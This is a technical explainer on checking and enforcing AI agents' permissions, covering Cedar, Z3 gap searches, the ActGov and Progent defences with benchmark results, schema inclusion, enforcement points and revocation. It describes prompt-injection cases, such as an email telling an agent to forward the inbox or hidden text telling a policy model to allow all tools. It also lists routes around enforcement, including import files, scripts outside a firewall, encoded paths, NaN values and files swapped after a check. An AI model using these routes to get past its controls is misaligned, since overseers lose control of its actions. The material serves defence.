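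Cedar's developers proved in the theorem prover Lean that rules which pass validation avoid most evaluation errors. They then tested the Lean version extensively against the Rust version that people use. The proof doesn't cover sums too large for 64 bits or references to users and resources that don't exist. Outside the default strict mode, a badly formed IP address or decimal can also cause an error. The proof also assumes that requests match the schema, and by default the application must ensure this. If the accounting system sends `amountCents` as text, a rule that passed validation will still fail. When the application's schema changes, somebody has to validate the existing rules again.

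This validator can't determine whether 50,000 cents is the right limit. It also checks each rule on its own, so it won't detect when two valid rules give different results.

### Gaps and conflicts in three banking rules

Mavračić's Policy Card for a bank's payments agent shows problems that can arise between rules. The paper prints three of the card's rules. Their conditions don't mention a currency, but the amounts below are in pounds because the card covers the UK's Faster Payments system.

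The first rule allows a payment of up to £2,000 to a known payee only if the customer's identity check has passed, the risk score is below 0.70, trust in the device is at least 0.5 and there is no sanctions hit.

The second sends a payment for human review if any of these conditions is met: a risk score of 0.70 or more, device trust below 0.5, a location mismatch, a payment of £1,000 or more to a new payee, or a recipient sanctions screening score of at least 0.6 but below 0.8.

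The third denies a payment if the identity check has not passed, there is a sanctions hit, the bank has flagged the account as a "mule" (one used to move stolen money), or a tampering check has failed.

The table applies these rules to six invented payments. Apart from the details given, each payment is low-risk and passes every check.

| Payment | Allow? | Escalate? | Deny? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200, known payee | yes | no | no |
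| £5,000, known payee | no | no | no |
| £400, new payee | no | no | no |
| £200, known payee, location mismatch | yes | yes | no |
| £200, known payee, mule flag | yes | no | yes |
| £200, known payee, screening score 0.9 | yes | no | no |

The £5,000 payment matches no rule. It is too large for the agent to make alone, but its size isn't a reason to escalate it if the payee is known. The £400 payment to a new payee also matches no rule. In both cases, the result depends on the enforcement software's default. If the default is to refuse, the bank's money is safe, but a customer can't pay a regular £5,000 bill, and no employee gets a request to approve it.

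The location mismatch matches both the allow and escalate rules, and the mule flag matches both the allow and deny rules, so the software needs an order of precedence. If it applied the first matching rule in the order printed, it would make the payment.

An overlap can be deliberate. People often write a general permission and then add exceptions, which works well if everyone agrees that the exceptions take priority. Mavračić mentions priority tags for ethical obligations, but the printed rules have none. On the project's website, Mavračić summarises the payments card without stating a default or an order of precedence.

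The paper calls these rules "selected", so the full card may contain others that close the gaps. Anyone who wants to use the card should run the same six payments through all its rules.

The derived authority in McGuinness's mission draft avoids both problems because it lists only permissions. A request outside the list is refused, and there are no deny rules to contradict it.

### Finding the gaps with a solver

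Trying payments one at a time can reveal a gap but can't prove that none remain. An SMT solver can do both. It takes a logical formula, which may contain numbers as well as true-or-false values, and either finds values that make the formula true ("sat", for satisfiable) or proves that none exist ("unsat"). For some formulas a solver stops without an answer or runs out of time, but simple comparisons like those in the banking rules are easy.

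To look for gaps, an engineer asks for a payment that matches none of the rules. In the Python interface of Z3, a widely used solver, the query is short once the three conditions have been written as formulas:

```python
s = Solver()
s.add(amount > 0, Not(allow), Not(escalate), Not(deny))
s.check()    # sat: at least one payment matches no rule
```

The banking rules are simple enough to work out by hand which payments no rule covers. A payment that does not trigger the deny rule must have passed the identity and tampering checks, with no sanctions hit and no mule flag. If it does not trigger the escalate rule either, its risk score and device trust are acceptable. The allow rule can then fail only if the amount is over £2,000 or the payee is new. A payment of £1,000 or more to a new payee would trigger escalation, so the only payments left uncovered are those over £2,000 to a known payee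 and those under £1,000 to a new one.

The solver would return one example, perhaps a payment of £2,001 to a known payee. After the bank adds a rule to escalate payments over £2,000, a second run finds a small payment to a new payee. If the bank escalates those too, the third run returns "unsat", which proves that every payment matches at least one rule. The proof assumes that every field has a value, so if the location data can be missing, the engineer has to include that case in the formulas.

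To find conflicts, the query searches for a payment that matches two rules. A payment can match both the allow and escalate rules only if it has a location mismatch or a screening score from 0.6 up to 0.8. It can match both the allow and deny rules only if it has a mule flag or failed a tampering check. Once the bank has set an order of precedence, it's more useful to check the final decision, for example whether the software would ever allow a payment with a mule flag. If denial takes priority, the answer is "unsat".

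The payment in the table has a screening score of 0.9 and isn't escalated. A score of 0.7 triggers escalation, though 0.9 presumably indicates a closer match to a sanctions list. Perhaps the bank's screening system reports a sanctions hit whenever the score reaches 0.8, in which case the deny rule applies and this payment can't occur. If the engineer adds that relation to the query, the solver will stop finding the example. The solver doesn't test the relation, so somebody still has to check that the screening system behaves that way.

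### ActGov's verified policies

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of search part of writing an agent's rules. The system describes each proposed tool call with a fixed set of records, each with only a few possible values. One shows whether the task permits the tool, another whether an approval is still outstanding, and another where an argument came from. Ordinary software computes some records from the state of the system. A language model fills in others by classifying text, and the system combines these values to produce the rest.

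Before deployment, a language model drafts rules from the tools' specifications, examples of normal work and records of successful attacks. Engineers also write safety assertions, such as a ban on sending data out of the system based on untrusted text. The Z3 solver then searches for a combination of records and a decision that satisfies the rules but violates an assertion. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. If every search returns "unsat", an administrator reviews the rules and the system freezes them. At runtime, the software applies the frozen rules to each call without running the solver.

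Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two collections of agent tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data the agent reads. They used half the attack cases to develop the rules and the other half for testing. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack and the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test and agent's model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ActGov | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, ActGov |
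|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| AgentDyn, MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-flash | 85.7% | 71.4% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.7% | 73.5% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8% | 75.5% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
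| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 61.2% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

Attacks almost never succeeded under ActGov, though most of them had failed without it too. The test used half of AgentDyn's 560 attack cases, so a 0.7% success rate is about two successful attacks. ActGov reduced task completion by between zero and almost 17 percentage points. Progent, a competing defence, did better on one measure in one comparison, completing 81.6% of tasks and letting through 0.8% of attacks on AgentDojo with DeepSeek's model. But with the same model, it completed only 21.7% of AgentDyn's more varied tasks.

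The rules worked much worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its normal tasks, compared with 60% under rules developed for AgentDyn. In the reverse experiment, completion on AgentDojo fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. The solver can't prevent this, because a set of rules that refuses everything satisfies any assertion about what the agent must never do. The developers rely on examples of normal work to find excessive refusals, and those examples came from a different set of tasks.

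The share of normal tasks completed also depended heavily on which model drafted the rules. When Zhang and colleagues had three models draft rules from the same examples without human review, the shares were 28%, 32% and 53%. Attack success was 0.7% or less with all three. The comparisons didn't include a version of ActGov without Z3, so they don't show how much of the protection came from the solver.

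The proof also covers only the records, not how the language model fills them in. If the model labels an amount copied from a supplier's invoice as coming from the controller, a rule against acting on untrusted amounts will let the posting through, even though Z3 found no error in the rule.

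## Deciding whether one mission stays within another

A mission's rules can be free of gaps and conflicts and still let the agent do more than the organisation allows. To detect this, a validator has to compare two missions. Mission A is within mission B if B permits every tool call that A permits. The validator must compare the permitted calls rather than the text, because a short document can permit far more than a long one, and two documents with different wording can permit exactly the same calls.

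This comparison has three uses. Before a mission takes effect, a validator compares it with the declared ceiling. When an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's mission must fit within the parent's. When somebody changes a mission in progress, comparing the new version with the old one shows whether the change narrows or expands the mission.

If a sub-agent's mission is within its parent's, and the parent's is within the ceiling, then the sub-agent's mission is also within the ceiling. A validator therefore only has to compare each mission with the one directly above it, provided nobody has lowered the ceiling in the meantime. For some pairs of missions, neither is within the other. For example, a mission for invoices from the supplier Acme and one for invoices from the supplier Brandt each permit calls that the other forbids.

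### The subset rule in the mission draft

McGuinness turns this definition into a rule that a program can apply to the derived authority one entry at a time. The server may put a narrower entry into a token only if its resource, actions and limits all pass a test against a single entry of the approved mission.

The resource must match the one in the approved entry exactly, unless that entry is set to `prefix`, in which case it also covers addresses beneath the one it names. With `prefix`, an entry for `https://erp.example.com/invoices` covers `/invoices/2026` but not `/invoices-archive`. Before comparing addresses for a `prefix` entry, the server puts both into a standard form, which includes resolving any `..` steps. Otherwise, `https://erp.example.com/invoices/../payroll` would appear to be beneath `/invoices`, although it leads to `/payroll`.

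Each action must match an approved action or belong to an approved family. The family `invoices.*` covers `invoices.read` and `invoices.q3.export`, but not `invoicesx.read`. A family can fit within a wider family, but never within a single named action.

Finally, every limit in the approved entry must also appear in the narrower one, with a value no wider than the original. The narrower entry may add other limits.

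The table shows how the rule applies to the invoice mission. The last row shows the result if the controller had approved the whole `invoices.*` family instead of only `invoices.read`.

| Approved entry | Proposed narrower entry | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `journal-entries.write`, up to 500.00 USD | same action, up to 200.00 USD | passes | 200 is no more than 500 |
| `journal-entries.write`, up to 500.00 USD | same action, no limit on the amount | fails | the limit is missing |
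| `journal-entries.write`, up to 500.00 USD | same action, up to 400.00 EUR | fails | the currencies differ |
| `invoices.*`, issued July to September | `invoices.q3.*`, same dates | passes | the second family is part of the first |

The server would also refuse a limit of 100 yen, which is worth less than a dollar. The draft doesn't define currency conversion. If it did, the same comparison could pass one day and fail the next as exchange rates change. In the last row, "q3" is only part of a name, and the accounting system determines which actions have names beginning with `invoices.q3`, so the proposed entry would fail without the date limits.

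A missing limit counts as the widest possible value because each limit takes away calls that the entry would otherwise permit. An entry with no `max_amount` permits adjustments of any size. This is easy to get wrong in code, since the check has to go through the limits of the wider entry:

```python
def limits_within(narrow, wide):
    return all(k in narrow and no_wider(k, narrow[k], wide[k])
               for k in wide)
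```

Here `no_wider` compares two values of the same limit. If the code looped over `narrow` instead, an entry with no limits would pass because there would be nothing to check.

### Comparing values instead of text

The draft calls its five general-purpose limits Common Constraints. For each one, McGuinness defines how to write a value, when one value is no wider than another, and how to combine two values. If the proposed amount is $5,000 and the ceiling is $1,000, combining them gives $1,000. An organisation that adds its own limit must define how to compare that limit's values.

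These comparisons use the amount, point in time or domain that the text represents. Comparing the text as strings would accept each of the following values, although each is wider than the approved value or falls outside it.

| Limit | Approved value | Proposed value | Compared as text | Compared by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | "500.00" | "1000.00" | smaller, because 1 comes before 5 | twice as large |
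| Latest issue date | "2026-09-30T23:59:59Z" | "2026-09-30T22:00:00-05:00" | earlier, because 22 comes before 23 | about three hours later |
| Recipient's domain | "example.com" | "pay-example.com" | has the same ending | a different domain |

The proposed date is 10 p.m. on 30 September in a time zone five hours behind UTC, which is 3 a.m. on 1 October in UTC. Text comparison can also cause wrongful refusals, because it would treat "500" and "500.00" as different amounts and "Mail.Example.com" as outside "example.com".

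### Where the subset rule is too strict or not enough

The server must refuse some requests even though they pass the subset rule. Each entry may carry a delegation policy that sets a maximum depth and lists the permitted delegates. Without one, no sub-agent may use the entry. In McGuinness's invoice example, AI agents up to two levels down may read the invoices, but nobody may delegate the posting of journal entries. The server therefore has to refuse a sub-agent's request to post adjustments of up to $100, even though the request is within the mission.

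The rule also rejects some requests that are within the mission. Suppose the agent requests a single entry for both reading invoices and posting adjustments, with the date limits and the $500 limit attached. Together, the two approved entries already permit every call this entry would permit. But neither contains both actions, so the server refuses the request. The agent can get the same authority by requesting two entries. This strictness is reasonable because it keeps the rule to a few simple comparisons.

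The draft also lets a mission include other kinds of entry, such as a policy written in Cedar. If the server has no rule for comparing two entries of a given kind, it can't check whether an edited copy is narrower than the original. It must then pass the entry on exactly as approved and only to the original recipient, and may not narrow or delegate it.

### Comparing two schemas

Missions with more detailed rules need a more general comparison. Suppose missions A and B each use a JSON Schema to describe the arguments an agent may send to `post_adjustment`. For this tool, A is within B if every set of arguments valid under A's schema is also valid under B's. Researchers call this schema inclusion or subschema checking.

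Comparing the text of two schemas doesn't show whether one is within the other. *Type Safety with JSON Subschema* (Habib, Shinnar and colleagues, 2019) points out that a schema listing 1 and 2 as its permitted values accepts the same values as one listing 2 and 1. A schema that requires a string but lists only the number 1 as a permitted value accepts nothing, so it is within every other schema.

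A program can instead look for a counterexample, meaning a set of arguments that A accepts and B rejects. JSON Schema can express this search as a schema of its own:

```
{"allOf": [A, {"not": B}]}
```

If nothing satisfies the combined schema, A is within B. Baazizi, Ghelli and colleagues (2026) report in *JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization* that deciding this is EXPTIME-complete if the schemas don't use `uniqueItems`, the keyword that forbids repeated items in a list. A correct program can always reach an answer, but in the worst cases the time it takes grows exponentially with the size of the schemas.

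The growth comes from the word "not". Suppose B offers 10 alternative forms for the arguments, each with rules for 10 fields. B rejects arguments only if they break at least one rule in every alternative. There are 10 ways to do this for each alternative, so a program that writes out every combination produces 10 billion cases.

Many regular-expression libraries support "look-around", which tests the text before or after the current position. Habib and colleagues exclude schema patterns that use it because comparing them is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case.

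The checker jsonsubschema rewrites both schemas into a standard form, splits them by type and applies a set of rules to each type. Its developers ran it on 8,548 pairs of schemas, nearly all consecutive versions of schemas from the Washington Post's publishing system and from Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. The checker gave no answer for 5.69% of the pairs, mostly because a schema referred to itself.

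Habib and colleagues also collected 298 pairs with known answers, and jsonsubschema was correct on all of them. They chose these pairs from those it could decide, so the result is evidence of its accuracy, not its coverage. An older tool was wrong in 40% of the cases it answered. In one group of 35 pairs, 6 were not subschemas, and the older tool reported all 6 as subschemas. A mission validator that made this mistake would approve a mission that expands another as if it narrowed it.

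Checkers that rely on such rules also fail to recognise some schemas that are within others. For example, schema A might let the field `region` be "EU" or "US", while schema B offers two alternatives, one for "EU" and one for "US". Both schemas permit the same values, but a common rule accepts A only if all of it fits within a single one of B's alternatives, so A is rejected. The mission draft's subset rule rejects the combined entry for reading and posting for the same reason.

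A complete search avoids this problem but can be very slow. On several collections based on real schemas, Baazizi and colleagues found that an existing complete method hit a 10-minute time limit in 13% to 90% of cases, depending on the collection. Their method tries the quick rule first and searches further only if that fails. They argue, under simplifying assumptions, that it is as fast as a rule-based checker whenever the rules are enough. The method covers older versions of JSON Schema, so a schema in version 2020-12 would first need rewriting.

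A mission validator that uses such a tool should treat a third answer, "don't know", like a timeout, as a failure to show containment. This can lead to an unnecessary refusal or request for approval. The invoice mission, with one amount, two dates and a short list of actions, is far from these limits.

### How Progent tests a change of policy

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply the comparison to agents whose permissions change while they work. In the paper's May 2026 version, a policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. A simplified policy for the invoice mission might be:

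```
allow read_invoice    when { quarter == "2026-Q3" }
allow post_adjustment when { -500 < amount and amount < 500 }
```

Conditions can also test whether a value is on a list, how long a list is, or whether text matches a pattern. A rule can allow or forbid a call. Progent applies the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. It can then stop the agent or ask the user what to do, but by default it returns an error message so the agent can try something else.

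A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest, so at this stage the model's input contains nothing that an attacker wrote.

After each tool call, a model first judges whether the policy might need to change. It does this without seeing the result of the call, which could contain an attacker's instructions. If it answers yes, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

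In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes adding three tools for reading email and using Slack. This is an expansion, so it needs approval. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model limits Slack messages to that recipient. Progent applies this change automatically because it narrows the policy. One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction and proposes allowing the forwarding, Progent detects another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

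To tell the two kinds of change apart, Progent uses the Z3 solver. A policy permits a call if no forbid rule matches it and at least one allow rule does. For each tool, the solver has to determine whether any arguments satisfy this condition:

```
new_policy_permits(arguments) and not old_policy_permits(arguments)
```

If the solver finds no arguments, for any tool, that the new policy permits and the old policy blocked, the change is a narrowing. Lowering the limit on adjustments from $500 to $300 is a narrowing, because every amount the new rule permits was already permitted. If the same update also added a tool for issuing refunds, the solver would find a refund that the old policy blocked, and the whole update would count as an expansion.

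The paper describes this test in two ways, which can give different results when an update swaps one permission for another. Suppose the old policy allows messages only to Alice and the new one allows them only to Bob. The overview defines an update as an expansion if the new set of permitted calls is "strictly larger", and as a narrowing otherwise. By that wording, the swap could pass as a narrowing, because the new policy no longer permits messages to Alice. But under the formal definition in section 4.3, an update is an expansion if it permits any call that the old policy didn't. A message to Bob is such a call, so the swap needs approval. Progent's algorithm follows the formal definition.

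That algorithm accepts or refuses an update as a whole. If the approver refuses the swap, the old policy presumably stays in force, so the agent can still write to Alice. Anyone who wanted to stop messages to Alice would have to propose that separately.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *monotonic confinement*. Between two approvals, each new policy must be within the one before it, so the set of calls the agent may make can only stay the same or shrink. The proof is short because Progent checks this condition before it applies any update automatically. The guarantee holds even if an attacker fully controls what the model proposes.

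### A ceiling that needs a forbid rule

Progent also supports generic policies, which stay fixed across tasks and could serve as an organisation's upper limit on permissions. Shi and colleagues state that the combined permissions always stay within those of the generic policy. Their printed algorithm doesn't ensure this, because it checks the generic policy first and checks the task's own policy only if no generic rule matches the call.

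Suppose a finance department writes its $1,000 ceiling as a generic rule that allows adjustments of up to $1,000. A task policy with a limit of $5,000 would still let the agent post a $3,200 adjustment, because no generic rule matches that amount, so the task policy applies. A task policy with a limit of $500 wouldn't stop a $740 adjustment, because the generic rule has already allowed it.

The department would need to write the ceiling as a generic rule that forbids adjustments above $1,000. Progent would then block the $3,200 adjustment even if the task policy permitted it, and would apply the task policy to adjustments of $1,000 or less.

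### What the Progent tests measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, whose tasks cover banking, Slack, travel and office work, and on ASB, a similar benchmark with ten scenarios and five types of attack. In the main tests, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies.

| Test | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, Progent |
|---|---|---|
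| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

On AgentDojo, the agents also had a generic policy that allowed harmless tools for reading information. They had no such policy on ASB, where most of the attacks that got through used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. No attacks succeeded when the rules were written by hand. All the tests left out two AgentDojo attacks that only steered the agent towards one legitimate hotel instead of another, because a policy on tool calls isn't designed to prevent that.

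In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore come from the policies that the model wrote, without any protection from refused expansions. Other settings on AgentDojo give a better idea of what approval adds:

| Setting | What happens to updates | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | the first policy stays in force | 2.5% |
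| Approve all | Progent applies every update | 1.0% |
| Deny all | Progent applies only narrowings | slightly below the "approve all" rate |
| Human review | a person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy alone prevented most of the attacks. The 0% under human review depends on the assumption that the reviewer would never allow payments to just anyone and would always refuse to add an attacker's address. Many real approvers will be less careful.

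Expansions made up only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo. At that rate, an agent that made 50 updates during a job would ask for approval about three times. An agent whose task was less clear at the start would probably ask more often.

Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it, though they show the completion rates in charts and don't give percentages in the text. Agents completed more tasks when policy updates were allowed and all approved than when the first policy stayed fixed. But in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the agent using DeepSeek's model with Progent left most of AgentDyn's tasks unfinished.

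Progent also protected agents when other models were used. With each model tested as the policy writer, fewer than 5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. For an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most attacks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the update step, such as hidden text telling the model to allow all tools. These raised the success rate only slightly, even when updates were approved automatically.

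In another test, on a system with one coordinating agent and six specialists, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded. But all seven agents shared one policy, so the test didn't cover whether each specialist's authority was within the coordinator's.

### The first policy and the approver

Monotonic confinement compares each policy with the one before it, so it can't correct a mistake in the first. Suppose the model reads "post adjustments under $500" and writes a rule that allows `post_adjustment` with any amount. The guarantee holds if every later policy narrows the one before it, but an invoice with hidden instructions can still get the agent to post a $4,000 credit. Progent accepts the first policy without anyone reading it unless it is set to human review.

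Villa, Kohno and colleagues (March 2026) make a similar objection in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They argue that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. They also warn that malicious text in a tool's result could lead the model to relax the rules, and suggest having a separate model evaluate updates. The solver in Progent's later May version deals with much of the second problem, because a misled model can't relax the rules unless somebody approves. The first problem remains, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request or a mistaken approval can give an agent too much authority.

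Whether an approver notices an expansion can depend on how it is shown. In a long policy, a change of recipient from Alice to Bob can look like a minor correction. When the solver finds an expansion, it can produce an example of a newly permitted call, such as a message to Bob, and an approval screen could show it. But a single example may not reveal how much the update permits. If an update removes the $500 limit, the solver might return an adjustment of $501, and an approver could mistake the change for a small exception.

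Automatic narrowing can interrupt the agent's work. Hidden text in an invoice might lead the model to remove `post_adjustment` from the policy. Progent would apply this change without requiring approval, since it permits nothing new, and the agent could no longer correct the ledger. Restoring the tool would expand the policy, so the reconciliation would have to wait until somebody approved the change.

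## Checking each tool call against the mission

Once a mission document is in force, the agent starts requesting tool calls, and an enforcement point has to compare each one with the document before the tool runs. The check can follow eight steps:

1. Intercept the call before it reaches the tool.
2. Parse the arguments and convert them to a standard form, such as a decimal amount in dollars.
3. Load the mission document and verify that nobody has altered it since approval.
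4. Check that the mission is active and hasn't expired.
5. Find a permission for the requested action.
6. Test the call against every limit attached to that permission.
7. Permit the call, refuse it or hold it for a person.
8. Record the decision and the reason.

The Python below covers steps 4 to 7. It assumes earlier code has turned the mission document into a table of permitted actions with their limits, and has fetched the invoice from the accounting system.

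```python
TESTS = {
    "issued_from": lambda v, call, inv: inv.issued >= v,
    "issued_to":   lambda v, call, inv: inv.issued <= v,
    "adjust_below_usd": lambda v, call, inv:
        call.currency == "USD" and abs(call.amount) < v,
}

def decide(call, mission, invoice, today):
    if mission.state != "active" or today > mission.expires:
        return "refuse", "mission not in force"
    limits = mission.permissions.get(call.action)
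    if limits is None:
        return "refuse", "action not permitted"
    for name, value in limits.items():
        if name not in TESTS:
            return "refuse", "unknown limit: " + name
        if not TESTS[name](value, call, invoice):
            return "refuse", name
    return "permit", None
```

Suppose that on 20 October the agent requests two adjustments to an invoice issued on 14 August, one of $320 and one of $740.

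| Step | $320 adjustment | $740 adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intercept | call held | call held |
| 2. Parse | 320.00 USD | 740.00 USD |
| 3. Load and verify | document unaltered | document unaltered |
| 4. State and expiry | active until 31 December | active until 31 December |
| 5. Permission | `adjustments.post` found | `adjustments.post` found |
| 6. Limits | date fits; 320 is below 500 | date fits; 740 is not below 500 |
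| 7. Decision | permit | refuse |
| 8. Record | permit | refuse, `adjust_below_usd` |

The model receives the refusal as the result of its call, so the agent can move on to other invoices and list this one for the controller. This function can only permit or refuse a call. To hold large adjustments for a person to review, it would need a third result for calls that fail only the amount limit.

### Calls that avoid the enforcement point

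Suppose the accounting system also offers `ledger.import`, which posts a file of adjustments. If the enforcement code covers only `adjustments.post`, the agent can put the $740 adjustment in a file and import it. A general-purpose tool such as a command shell is worse, because it can reach any system the agent's machine can reach.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a tool-call firewall that developers can install with one line of code. That line modifies the libraries through which an agent program communicates with the model, so the firewall can intercept each tool call in the model's response without changes to the rest of the agent's code. It supports 14 agent frameworks. Yuan and colleagues explicitly exclude calls made outside the modified libraries from the firewall's protection. A script that the agent writes and then runs with a permitted tool could make such a call.

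The best place for the check is the last component that can stop the action. For the invoice mission, this is the accounting system or a gateway that holds the only password to it. A call that takes an unexpected route to the ledger then still gets checked. Developers can also hide forbidden tools from the model to reduce forbidden requests, but this last component still has to check every call in case the model names a hidden tool.

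### Arguments with two readings

If the enforcement point and the tool interpret a call's arguments differently, the enforcement point approves one action and the tool carries out another. For example, if the agent sends the amount 4000, the enforcement point might read it as cents and approve an adjustment of $40, while the tool reads it as dollars and posts $4,000.

Web addresses can cause the same problem. In an address, `%2e` is another way to write a dot. A checker that doesn't decode it will treat `/invoices/%2e%2e/payroll` as an address beneath `/invoices`, while a server that decodes it may return the payroll.

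Some values make a comparison misleading. Python's standard JSON reader accepts `NaN` ("not a number"), although the JSON standard doesn't allow it. With ordinary floating-point numbers, `NaN` is neither below 500 nor above it. The code above permits only amounts below 500, so it refuses `NaN`. A check written to refuse amounts of 500 or more would let `NaN` through.

The usual remedy is to parse the arguments once and send the tool the parsed values instead of the original text. This works well for amounts and dates, but less well for database queries and shell commands, because the checker would have to predict what another program will do with them.

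### Why the mission can't live only in the model's context

A model's context is the text it receives on each turn, and its length is limited. During a long task, agent software often makes room by deleting old messages or replacing them with a summary. After 200 invoices, the summary might read "reconcile Q3 invoices and post adjustments", without the words "under $500". The model would then have no reason to avoid a $740 adjustment, even though nobody had attacked it and it had followed its instructions up to that point.

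If the enforcement point loads the mission document from storage that the agent can't change, the limit is still $500. The refusal can also include the limit, which puts it back into the model's context. Asking the same model whether each call fits the mission wouldn't protect the limit in this way, because the model's answer would depend on the same summary.

The enforcement point also has to load the right document. An agent may have several missions, and if it could name the mission for each call, it could always choose the one that grants the most authority. In the mission draft, the authorization server determines the mission from the grant or token that the agent presents. McGuinness forbids the server to derive authority from a mission identifier that the agent supplies.

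### What the mission's hashes prove

The server detects changes to an approved mission using SHA-256, a function that turns data of any length into a short value called a hash. Changing a single character gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

The server computes one hash over the task, meaning the approved proposal, and another over the authority derived from it. For each, it wraps the data in an envelope like this:

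```
{ "typ": "mission-authority-set",
  "iss": "https://as.example.com",
  "value": [ the approved entries ] }
```

The `typ` label prevents anyone from passing off the hash of a task as the hash of an authority. The server's address under `iss` ties the hash to that server. The server then writes the envelope in a standard form of JSON and hashes the result. This form fixes the spacing and field order so that different programs produce the same bytes.

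The comparison is stricter than the subset rule, since "500.00" and "500.0" produce different hashes, as do lists with the same items in a different order. If a component reformats the document while storing it, the hash will no longer match, even though the agent's authority is the same.

Suppose somebody changes the limit in the stored record from 500.00 to 5000.00. An auditor can detect the change by hashing the altered authority and comparing the result with the original hash. However, anyone who can alter the record may also be able to replace the hash stored with it, since computing a hash requires no secret. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the original hash from somewhere else, such as a token, since each token contains the authority hash under the server's digital signature. The basic token format doesn't include the task hash, so the auditor would need a protected copy of that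 from another source.

The accounting system often can't repeat the auditor's calculation because the hash covers all of the approved authority, while a token may carry only part of it, such as permission to read invoices. A system that holds the full authority can compute the hash and check that the token's entries fall within that authority. Otherwise, it enforces the entries in the signed token and keeps the hash for later audits. Missions with identical authority have the same authority hash, so the hash doesn't identify the mission.

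McGuinness states that neither hash proves that the approver understood the task or that the server displayed it correctly. A faulty approval page could show a limit of $50 while the server records 500.00. Both hashes would still match the record, so they wouldn't reveal the error. An optional companion draft adds a hash of the information prepared for the approval screen, but that hash doesn't cover what the screen actually showed.

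### How a revoked mission stays usable

In the draft, a mission is active, revoked or expired. The server issues tokens only for active missions. Extensions may add other states, such as paused, and software that doesn't recognise a mission's state must treat the mission as inactive.

Revoking a mission doesn't cancel the tokens already issued. If the server issues a 300-second token at 10:00 and the controller revokes the mission at 10:01, the accounting system will still accept the token until 10:05. An agent that posts one adjustment every two seconds could post 120 more in that time, worth as much as $60,000 in total.

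If tokens lasted only 30 seconds, the agent could continue for at most that long after a revocation, but it would need ten times as many tokens. The 200 tokens that the draft's example allows would then last only 100 minutes of continuous work.

The accounting system can instead check the token with the authorization server before each posting, an optional procedure called token introspection. The server reports the token as active only if both the token and the mission are still valid. If the controller has revoked the mission, the reply includes the state "revoked", so the accounting system can distinguish a cancelled mission from a faulty token. A revocation that arrives just after the reply won't stop that posting. The organisation has to decide separately what happens when the server can't be reached.

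Ordinary expiry doesn't have this gap, because the server is not allowed to issue a token that expires after the mission does. Neither expiry nor revocation reverses adjustments that the agent has already posted.

### Permissions and limits that need outside information

To test the date limit, the checker should look up the invoice number in the accounting system and use the issue date stored there. It should not rely on any date the agent's request may include, because a model can misread a date or copy a false one from a hostile document.

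A permission also depends on what the tool named in the mission document actually does. If the supplier of the accounting software updates `adjustments.post` so that it also refunds the customer, the mission will permit refunds that nobody approved. One precaution is to save a hash of the tool's published description when the mission is approved and refuse calls if the description later changes. This won't detect a change to the tool's code if the description stays the same.

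The sample code loops through the limits in the mission and rejects the tool call if it has no test for one of them. A function with three hard-coded tests would ignore a new `supplier` limit and let the agent adjust any supplier's invoices.

The code checks one call at a time, so a hundred adjustments of $499 each all pass. Enforcing a limit on their total requires a record of earlier calls.

### Changes between the check and the posting

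A call can be within the mission when it is checked and outside it a moment later. Suppose the mission permits `ledger.import`, and the enforcement point reads `batch.csv` and finds a single adjustment of $320. Before the accounting system opens the file, a script the agent started earlier changes the amount to $3,200. The call's arguments don't change, because they contain only the file's name.

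Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Holding a call for human review lengthens the gap. In Yuan and colleagues' firewall, a call can wait up to five minutes for a reviewer, and the invoice or the mission may change in the meantime.

The enforcement point can copy the file's contents and send the copy to the accounting system, so that later changes to the file don't affect what is posted. If the check and the posting happen in different components, the permit can include a hash of the exact arguments and expire within seconds. The component that posts the adjustment then recomputes the hash and refuses the call if it differs. The permit should also be valid for only one call, or the agent could use it to post the same $320 twice.

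Another IETF draft would leave evidence of such changes. It defines a signed record with a hash of the request the system authorised, and a paired record with a hash of the request it sent. An auditor can compare the two hashes, but the adjustment may already be in the ledger by then.

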